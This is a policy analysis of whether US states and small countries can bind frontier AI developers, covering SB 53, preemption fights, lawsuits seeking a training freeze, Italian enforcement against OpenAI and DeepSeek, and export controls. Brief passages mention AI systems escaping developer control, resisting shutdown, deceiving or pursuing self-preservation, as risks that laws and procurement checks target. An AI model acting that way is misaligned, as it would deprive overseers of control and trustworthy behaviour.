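Several leading developers are based in California, so its courts have power over them wherever they train their models. The state is also a market of about 39 million people that developers don't want to lose. Few other governments have both advantages.

California also risks losing the companies it hosts. In 2025 OpenAI warned legislators that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the state environmental law that critics blame for making building slow and expensive. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, called the debate a game of chicken over how far legislators could go before the state's biggest source of tax revenue began to leave. Moving its headquarters wouldn't free a company from SB 53, which has no requirement that a developer be based in the state, but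 the move would make the company harder to sue and cost California some tax revenue.

Vermont has about 650,000 people and no frontier developers to drive away. It could copy SB 53 and cover anyone who offers a frontier model to Vermonters, as New York does for its own residents. Compliance would cost developers little, because they would already have the required documents. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three existing laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers operate in those states and nationwide.

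But Vermonters can already read a framework that a company publishes for California. A Vermont copy of California's law would mainly give the state its own incident reports and let its attorney general sue if California's chose not to. The reports would have some value, because California exempts the ones it receives from public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries.

Developers might stop serving Vermont if it imposed anything stricter. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned in December that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers has an interest in saying so, and he was talking about smaller businesses, but the threat is more believable against Vermont than against California.

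Small states are sometimes willing to regulate AI, though. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 after CCIA asked the governor to veto it. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He withdrew it earlier in the year.

### Washington's attempts to stop the states

The federal government can displace state AI laws only with a strong enough legal instrument. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, attached to a budget bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

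President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to fight state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some funds from a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, and agencies were to consider withholding other grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child safety laws alone. Governors of both parties objected, including Florida's Ron DeSantis, who said that "an executive order can't block states".

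DeSantis was right that the order does not directly override state laws. An order that only instructs agencies is not a federal law, so the Supremacy Clause does not place it above state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument days after the signing in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). The order could still harm a state through lawsuits and lost grants, and losing broadband money would probably hurt a rural state more than California.

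The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took another route on July 1, 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Its theory was that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the doctrine of implied preemption, courts can strike down a state law that obstructs a federal statute, even if Congress never said the statute overrides state law. But a policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law, and judges would decide for themselves whether a conflict exists. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling.

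Only Congress can settle the question quickly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are built, while still letting them regulate how people use AI. The two then split the draft into eleven bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The one on frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23.

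The FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties on developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, covering safety plans, incident reports and outside review. In return, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same areas. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed in a November 19 outline to replace Section 9(b) with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors while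 people do little of the work. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on December 1.

A federal floor would leave states much freer, but someone would have to decide whether a state rule is "more protective" than the federal one. That is easy for an Illinois audit requirement but harder for a state rule that demands different tests from the federal ones, and a developer could sue over such a rule.

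At a panel in Washington on December 1, Fiefia, Schruers and Butler disagreed about preemption, but all three doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law soon. Fiefia was not confident that it could do so within twelve months, Butler didn't expect it to, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia also objected to a three-year freeze on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Under that division, a proposed ban on training would be a federal matter.

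### Colorado changed its law before a judge could rule

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, rather than frontier AI specifically. It required developers and users of those systems to guard against discrimination. After the legislature postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it, and the Justice Department also went to court against it.

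Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, about six weeks before the act was due to take effect. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about their use of AI. EPIC, which favors strong state rules, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on either suit.

The federal government and xAI therefore got much of what they wanted without having to prove that the original act was unlawful. A lawsuit costs the state money, puts a law in doubt just as companies must prepare to comply, and gives legislators who already dislike the law a reason to reopen it. Hill County in Texas later gave up its data center pause in much the same way. Colorado had far more money for lawyers than Hill County, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, had threatened to sue over the executive order, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption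 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but he could defend only the law that the legislature left in place.

It's hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered. Colorado had delayed the act once before anyone sued, so the legislature was clearly uneasy about it, and the June deadline would have forced a decision anyway. The suits also didn't deter Illinois, which enacted its audit requirement less than two months after Colorado's retreat. The Illinois law copied a design that at least one big developer had supported, which may explain why the two states acted differently.

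Because Colorado settled the dispute by rewriting its law, other states were also left without an answer. They would have learned what to avoid if a court had ruled against Colorado, and a ruling in its favor would have protected them.

### Could a state ban training above a threshold?

Suppose a state decided that disclosure was not enough and banned training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. It could write the ban in several ways, with very different chances in court. A territorial ban would forbid such training inside the state. A sales ban would forbid anyone from offering residents a model trained above the limit, wherever the training happened. A company ban would forbid any developer that does business in the state from training such a model anywhere in the world.

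#### Preemption

The state's best argument is that Congress has passed no law for the ban to conflict with. The administration reviews some frontier models before release, but Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* argues that it set up this process without legislation. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a federal framework in which developers may voluntarily offer early access to their models. Because that program is voluntary, a state ban would have little to obstruct. The 99–1 vote also makes it harder to argue that Congress implicitly wanted to keep states from regulating AI.

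The federal government would argue that frontier AI is a matter of national defense and foreign policy. A judge struck down Oakland's nuclear ordinance partly because defense belongs to the federal government, and the armed forces now use AI models. A state ban that stopped a contractor from training a model for the Pentagon would be at serious risk of being struck down. The drafters could avoid most of that risk by exempting federal work. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

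A future federal statute is the bigger threat to a state training ban. The June draft would have blocked such a ban because it covered how companies build models. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, concerned transparency, audits and incident reports, so a ban might have survived it. Under Trahan's floor, a ban would probably survive as a more protective state law, unless the final text says otherwise.

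#### The limits on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden it too heavily. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (Supreme Court, May 2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were confined in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, and the producers argued that California was regulating farms far outside its borders.

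The Court ruled against them, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere, as long as it doesn't favor local producers. This makes a state ban on selling AI models much easier to defend. Vermont could argue that it is deciding what companies may sell in Vermont, and that the same rule applies to developers from Burlington and San Francisco. A federal judge in Los Angeles also dismissed the claim that two California climate disclosure laws regulated business in other states, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

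Developers would turn to an older test, which strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply it, and four of them would have let the producers' case continue. Under this test, leakage is a legal problem as well as a practical one. If a company barred from training a model in one state trains it in the next, residents of the first state face the same catastrophic risk, and the local benefit is close to zero. The state could reply that it wants no part in building something dangerous, much as Californians wanted no part in cruel farming, and some judges would accept that argument.

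The company ban is the version most vulnerable to legal challenge. It would restrict what a California firm does in a Texas data center because the firm has a few thousand customers in Vermont. In *Ross* the Court distinguished California's rule from laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state, and challengers would argue that the company ban is one of those laws. The ban is also the only version that would much affect frontier development if a small state passed it.

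#### The First Amendment

Courts have not settled whether training a model is speech. A state would argue that training is conduct, because it consists of running many chips for a long time, and that a limit on the number of operations is unrelated to the content of the model's output. Courts allow laws that incidentally burden speech if they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and don't burden more speech than necessary.

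Developers can reasonably argue that a ban on making a model restricts speech. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and distributing information is speech, and federal appeals courts have treated computer code as protected expression. A model mainly produces text, so banning its creation could look like banning a printing press. The threshold would also cover harmless models, which suggests that the law burdens more speech than necessary.

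The legislature's reasons would matter here. SB 53 lists three sources of catastrophic risk from AI, which are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes the AI commits without human oversight, and its escape from the developer's control. A ban justified by weapons advice looks like a restriction on dangerous information, which courts are very suspicious of, while one justified by AI systems that hack computers on their own looks like ordinary regulation of dangerous conduct.

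The disclosure laws already in force face a milder version of the same problem, because they compel companies to speak. In August 2025 a judge refused to block either of California's two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies to report their emissions, which he treated as factual information that a state can demand fairly easily. SB 261 requires them to assess their financial risk from climate change, which is more subjective, so he applied a stricter test and found that the law met it too. EIN Presswire's *Ongoing Legal Battle Over California's Climate-Related Disclosure Laws* reports that the businesses appealed within a week. In November 2025 the appeals court suspended SB 261, but not SB 253, while it considered the case.

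An AI incident report resembles the emissions figures, while a developer's assessment of its own catastrophic risk is closer to the climate risk report. A lawsuit against SB 53 would therefore probably challenge the risk assessments first.

The territorial ban is the easiest to defend in court but also the easiest to avoid, since a developer can train in another state. After *Ross*, a sales ban has a fair chance of being upheld, unless it fails on free speech grounds. The company ban would probably fail.

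### Asking a judge for a freeze

Four nonprofits have tried to get a ban without a new law. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *Just the Docs*, Nagle's summary of the court papers, they want an order that would stop the companies from building or deploying any system more capable than their current best and bar AI systems from directing AI research autonomously.

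The suit seeks restrictions that no legislature has agreed to impose. It rests on a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them. The plaintiffs say the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. Athrappully reports that they also rely on what they describe as California's public policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI and protecting computer systems from unauthorized access.

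The plaintiffs' evidence comes largely from the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of disastrous outcomes at about 25 percent. The plaintiffs can also point to SB 53's provision that its duties add to other law rather than replace it. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private party must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* explains.

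The companies' best reply is probably to cite SB 53. California's legislature studied catastrophic risk from frontier models, chose disclosure over prohibition, and let only the attorney general sue for penalties. A judge who ordered a freeze would override that choice at the request of four private groups. OpenAI made a related argument in 2025, when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of his state until the company adopted safety measures. OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the resident's own account, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published by Today Headline. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means, since a model can improve at coding and get worse at something else.

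If the nonprofits won, the order would bind the companies themselves, so they couldn't avoid it by moving a training run to Texas. That makes San Francisco a sensible place to sue.

State attorneys general have asked for similar orders from much weaker positions. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, under consumer protection and public nuisance law. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* lists Idaho, Montana and West Virginia among them. Most of their complaints concern ChatGPT's effects on young users, but they also want the courts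 to keep OpenAI from working on self-improving AI until the company can guarantee that such systems will act in keeping with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

Montana has just over a million people, but its courts can hear a claim that a chatbot harmed a Montanan, and they could fine OpenAI or order it to change what it offers in the state. An order about OpenAI's research in San Francisco would have a much weaker connection to Montana, and the company would raise the same objections that it would to a company ban.

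## Can a small country bind an AI developer based abroad?

If a Montana court orders OpenAI to pay damages, California's courts have to honor the judgment. But American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so a foreign government has to rely on whatever the developer has inside its borders, such as an office, paying customers or a listing in local app stores.

Most governments in this position have not tried to bind the developer at all. Schwab and colleagues, who found no frontier developer headquartered in any of their twenty jurisdictions, also collected the rules those jurisdictions had written by July 30, 2026. The sample runs from Kenya and Peru to Germany and Japan, and counts the European Union as a jurisdiction of its own. Five researchers read statutes, regulations, official guidance, strategies and pending bills, and kept the 101 documents that dealt with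 general-purpose AI. They looked for four kinds of rule:

- duties to assess large-scale risks
- duties to test a model or to check claims about it
- prohibitions, and arrangements for noticing when someone breaks them
- duties to report serious incidents

When a search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were guidance, strategy or unpassed bills. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability, and 13 ban a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

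This pattern makes sense for governments that cannot reach the developer. They can enforce a ban on a use, such as deepfakes in an election campaign, against someone in the country whom the police or a regulator can find. A ban on a capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, has little effect unless somebody tests the model before release, and the company that could do so is usually abroad. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and checking, but only six were in binding law.

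One paper concludes in its abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Its detailed findings, however, count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as a second rule that reaches the company that built the model. South Korea has 52 million people and large technology companies of its own, so even if Article 30 counts, no small state has imposed such a duty.

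The figures describe legal texts, not how officials use them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Few of these governments have tried to impose a binding duty on developers, so the study can't show whether one would work. Italy provides better evidence because it has acted against several foreign AI companies. It has about 59 million people and is backed by EU law, so if it struggled, a country of five million would probably struggle more.

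### Fining a company that can choose its regulator

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante found that the company had used people's personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis.

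The Court of Rome annulled the fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI. It did so on March 18, 2026, because the case should have gone to Ireland, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a recognised base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for cross-border conduct. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. OpenAI therefore never had to show that the Garante was wrong about the data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the enforcement record in its subtitle as one fine and "zero survivors".

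A country outside the EU would not lose a case this way, since it has no one-stop shop, but it still needs something to collect a fine from. The usual remedy is to require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, as the GDPR does. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, had not appointed one, and the Garante could only add the omission to its list of violations.

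### Ordering a service to stop

The Garante had more success with a smaller demand on OpenAI in 2023. On March 31 it ordered a temporary limit on the company's processing of Italian users' data. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so OpenAI had to stop serving Italy or disobey. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" and stop offering ChatGPT there, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI itself blocked visitors from Italy.

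On April 12 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, to be met by April 30. They covered openness with users, people's rights over their data, and the legal basis for training on it (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). ChatGPT was back in Italy on April 28. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) quoted the regulator's account of the changes, which mostly gave people better information and easier ways to exercise their rights. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI had to alter the model.

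Some Italians got around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the user appears to be there. Searches for "VPN" rose in Italy during the block and fell back afterwards, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) also found that more Italians used Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides where traffic comes from.

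Neither result shows how many people got around the block, because searching for "VPN" doesn't mean someone connected to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7 percent just after the ban, so the block did inconvenience people, though the earlier study found that their output recovered fairly quickly. They may have switched to other tools, since the order covered only OpenAI's ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, was still available, and so were Claude and Bard, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

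### DeepSeek and the missing power to block

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The Garante confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores but found that the website still worked and registered users could log in. On January 30 it held that DeepSeek clearly offered its service to people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately, with criminal penalties and fines for disobeying (Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)). ThePrint had reported the day before the order that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it.

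The next step would have been network blocking, in which internet providers refuse to connect customers to a site. The Garante wrote to an association of providers about DeepSeek but did not ask them to block it, because no Italian law let it demand this on privacy grounds. The providers said they were open to talks but did not block the site. Other Italian laws require providers to block illegal gambling sites and pirated football streams. The Garante told Il Sole 24 Ore that without a similar power "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures" (Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*).

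A small country could pass a law giving it the power to block foreign AI services before it needs to use that power. Determined users would still get around a block with VPNs, but many casual users would give up, and a government worried about mass use might accept that result.

Such a restriction would do much less against downloadable models. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* notes that DeepSeek's model is open-source. A company in Milan that runs its own copy sends no data to China, which removes one of the Garante's main objections. But the copy has the same abilities, so running it locally would not help a government worried about what the model could do. The largest versions need expensive servers, so officials could still act against local firms that host them, but they could do little about a student running a smaller version on a laptop.

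A different Italian regulator later got DeepSeek to cooperate, less than a year after the company had said it was not in the Italian market. In June 2025 the competition authority, AGCM, began investigating whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that it may produce false information. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January that DeepSeek had accepted binding commitments, which closed the case. The company put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and promised to invest in reducing such errors (AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026)).

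### Conditions on public contracts

A government can set conditions on what it buys without having to find or block the developer. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets that suppliers must satisfy, according to Schwab and colleagues. It requires testing before an agency puts a system into use and again after a major model update.

The Australian state of New South Wales, with about eight million people, has a more searching assessment framework, which its agencies must use. It covers whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These are close to the dangers people worry about in frontier models, and the state added checks for them to its purchasing rules without needing anyone's permission.

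Purchasing conditions are weak because an agency usually buys a finished product, often from a reseller that did not build the model and can't answer questions about it. The developer may decide that one state's contracts are not worth the trouble. Refusing to buy also leaves the same model on sale to everyone else in the state. A government can extend its reach a little by setting conditions for businesses it already supervises. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is guidance, but banks tend to follow guidance from the body that licenses them.

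### When a developer complies and when it leaves

OpenAI's retreat and return, and DeepSeek's warnings in Italian, make more sense if each company was weighing the cost of meeting a demand against the value of the market. As an invented example, suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, including $120 million, or 0.3 percent, from a small country. If serving that country's customers costs $40 million a year, leaving would reduce the firm's annual profit by $80 million.

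| What the country demands | Cost to the firm | Gain or loss from staying, first year | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local paperwork | $20 million | $60 million gain | Comply |
| An extra filter for local users | $60 million | $20 million gain | Comply, reluctantly |
| A retrained model | $500 million | $420 million loss | Withdraw |

The firm would need more than six years of sales in that country to earn back the cost of retraining, and developers replace their models much sooner. If the same demand came from a market worth a fifth of its revenue, or $8 billion a year, the firm would probably retrain and keep selling.

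Raising the penalty would not help the small country if the firm keeps nothing there that officials could seize. The firm could leave instead of paying, so the country's bargaining power is limited to what its market is worth to the firm. A fine of $1 billion would deter the firm no more than one of $80 million.

A developer's decision can also depend on other countries and on its competitors. It might refuse the $20 million paperwork if it expected thirty other countries to demand their own versions, at a total cost of $600 million. George Shultz similarly worried that if the United States made an exception for New Zealand, other countries would want one too. But a developer that withdraws leaves its customers to competitors, as OpenAI did for four weeks in Italy, so it is more willing to pay unless the rule drives its competitors out too.

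A firm with no presence in the country can also stay and ignore the order, as DeepSeek did with the Garante. If the firm leaves, a government that wanted the model off the local market gets what it asked for, except that some people may still use the model through a VPN. But if the government wanted a safer model, it loses its influence over the developer and its residents lose the product.

### Does a rule in one market change the model everywhere?

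Small countries might benefit from rules that larger markets impose. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. Mark Easton, who heads a New Zealand consultancy, expects this to happen with AI, saying that when Europe sets requirements, "vendors design to those standards" (IT Brief New Zealand's *NZ faces legal and sovereignty risks as EU AI rules take effect* (2026)). He was warning that New Zealand would have no say in those standards.

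Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposed views on whether the EU's AI rules will change what developers do elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that AI is unlike data protection. Companies that rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR had no reason to keep a second, weaker system for other customers, but an AI developer can sell the same model in every market and change only the documents that come with it. It can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else a short notice, at almost no extra cost, because the expensive part, the model, already exists.

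Iradukunda had taken the opposite view in 2025, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. On this view, a developer that follows the code in Europe follows it everywhere, because building a separate model for each market would be very expensive. Users in countries outside the EU, such as New Zealand, would therefore benefit from the code too.

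The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a rule may eventually force changes to the model itself. Whether a requirement changes the product elsewhere depends on how a developer can satisfy it. Without changing the weights, a developer can add a warning, a filter or an age check for one country's users, or prohibit a use in its terms of service. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) pointed out that the developers of GPT-3 already barred customers from using it to help decide who gets credit, jobs or housing, uses that the AI Act would class as high-risk. But removing dangerous material from the training data, or protecting the weights from theft, can't be done for Europe alone.

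Testing falls somewhere between the two. A developer that tests a model for the EU can use the results in every market, but it might act on them only for European customers.

Iradukunda's argument also depends on developers following the code, which binds only the companies that signed it. The EU's powers to enforce the AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026 (Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026)), so there is little record yet of what the EU will insist on. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, describes another possibility, in which the act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other's rules.

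A small state can hope for its own rules to influence what a company does in other countries only where compliance costs little and is hard to confine to one country. Italy had a small effect of this kind in 2023, when OpenAI extended some of its new information to users outside Europe. A requirement to publish test results could work the same way, because anyone can read results that a company publishes in one country.

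### Leicht's case against trying

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy in middle powers (significant economies without a frontier developer), thinks trying to bind foreign developers is a mistake. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that regulating American developers from abroad achieves little, because once a European rule became burdensome, a developer could use its economic weight and the US government's help to escape it. He says such rules worked when officials could negotiate them quietly, as with the GDPR, but AI now gets too much political attention for that. He is also unsure how much the EU's code adds to the transparency that California already requires.

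His second claim is that such regulation does harm. American advocates of AI safety now have to answer the charge that they want to import European methods, and public talk of using foreign law to constrain the United States has made treaties harder to reach. A safety movement also loses credibility with its own government when it asks the country to use its limited influence to benefit the whole world.

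Leicht recommends that middle powers instead prepare for the effects of AI by defending against criminal misuse and protecting their economies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. New Zealand's strategy of adopting models developed by others is close to that advice.

Schwab and colleagues reply that nobody had the evidence to judge Leicht's argument, because earlier surveys listed AI laws without recording what duties they imposed or on whom. Their results partly support him, since almost no government outside the EU binds developers. But they think countries can close many of the gaps they found without waiting for an international agreement.

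Discussing Leicht's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oladimeji agreed that middle powers probably can't stop the race to build advanced AI but thought they could decide whether its arrival is "controlled or catastrophic". He also objected that Leicht was thinking of places like Canada and Britain, which have working institutions and real technical capacity.

Leicht's first claim is the stronger of the two. The Italian cases fit it, because regulators got warnings, information and forms but failed when they wanted a fine or a complete stop. But he is discussing attempts to change how Americans build AI, and a rule requiring warnings in Italian is not meant to do that. His evidence that regulation backfires is mostly his reading of the political mood. Illinois passed the strictest frontier law in the United States about six months after his essay, so regulation's association with Europe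 has not stopped American legislators from passing AI laws.

### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands has about 18 million people and no frontier AI developer, but it is home to ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Manufacturers of leading AI chips depend on these machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht names controls on ASML's exports as one of the few ways a middle power could slow AI down.

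The legal side is simple because ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export these machines. If the government refuses, the machine stays in the country. ASML is Dutch, so the government does not have to fine a foreign company or find its servers to enforce its decision. The foreign buyer is in the same position as the US Navy when New Zealand refused the Buchanan.

The Dutch government has used this power against China. In 2018 it approved the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker, but the United States lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the government let the licence lapse before ASML had shipped the machine. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking technology to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The Dutch government announced new rules in March 2023, and from September 1 ASML also needed licences for its more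 advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. Japan brought in similar controls in July 2023.

The Netherlands made these rules itself, since EU law lets a member state add its own export controls on security grounds, but it did so under American pressure. The United States also had leverage because ASML's machines contain American parts, and the light source for the EUV machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego. In late 2023, Washington used those parts as grounds to extend its own rules to some older ASML machines. The Dutch government took over licensing for those models in September 2024, which restored its authority over the exports without loosening the restrictions.

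The Dutch case shows that a small country with a necessary input can enforce a restriction that a great power opposes. It is much weaker evidence that the country could do so alone, because another great power wanted the restriction and would have applied much of it anyway. The Netherlands has not tried the harder step of refusing machines to Taiwan or the United States to slow down frontier AI. Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal", and any American retaliation would add to the harm.

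An export ban would also take years to affect chip production, because factories would keep running the machines they already have. Refusing spare parts and repairs would have an effect sooner. Either way, the Dutch would restrict chips of every kind, since the same lithography machines can print chips for hospital scanners and frontier models.

Even ASML may not stay in the Netherlands. In March 2024, after the company had complained about limits on foreign workers and hinted that it might expand elsewhere, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Veldhoven. Barring ASML from selling to its biggest customers would give it a much stronger reason to leave.

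## What would a small state risk by restricting AI?

A government that restricts AI might face retaliation from a larger state, such as tariffs or visa bans. Its residents and businesses might lose access to foreign models and chips, and the country might miss growth that AI would have brought. Retaliation is the best documented of these risks, although most of the evidence comes from disputes over taxes and social media.

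### The digital taxes New Zealand and Canada gave up

New Zealand kept its nuclear ban after the United States suspended their alliance, but in 2025 it abandoned a digital services tax on technology companies before collecting any of it. Such a tax takes a share of the revenue that large online companies earn from a country's users, whether or not they report a profit there. The Labour government introduced the *Digital Services Tax Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2023) on August 30, 2023. The NZ Herald reported that the tax would take 3 percent of New Zealand revenue from companies with more than €750 million in annual digital revenue worldwide and more than NZ$3.5 million from New Zealand users.

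New Zealand's foreign ministry advised waiting for an international agreement because the United States might retaliate. The government's disclosure statement for the *Digital Services Tax Bill* warned that exporters could lose income to retaliatory tariffs.

In February 2025 President Trump promised tariffs against governments whose "tax or regulatory structure" placed discriminatory or disproportionate burdens on American companies. He listed fines and penalties as well as taxes, so a fine under an AI law could also lead to tariffs. New Zealand's revenue minister, Simon Watts, dropped a digital services tax bill on May 20. Newstalk ZB's *NZ scraps $100m a year tax after Donald Trump's 'extortion' claims* (2025) put the lost revenue at about NZ$100 million a year.

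RNZ's *Labour slams 'big tax breaks' for tech giants* (2025) reports that Watts credited the decision to drop the bill to progress on a shared tax system at the OECD. He did not blame Washington. His explanation is weak, because the Trump administration had already withdrawn from those negotiations, according to Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. By January 2026 the part of the OECD project meant to replace digital taxes had "indefinitely stalled", according to Law360's *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (2026). But the governing coalition had inherited the bill from Labour and never much liked it. American pressure probably determined when the bill was dropped, and perhaps whether it was dropped at all.

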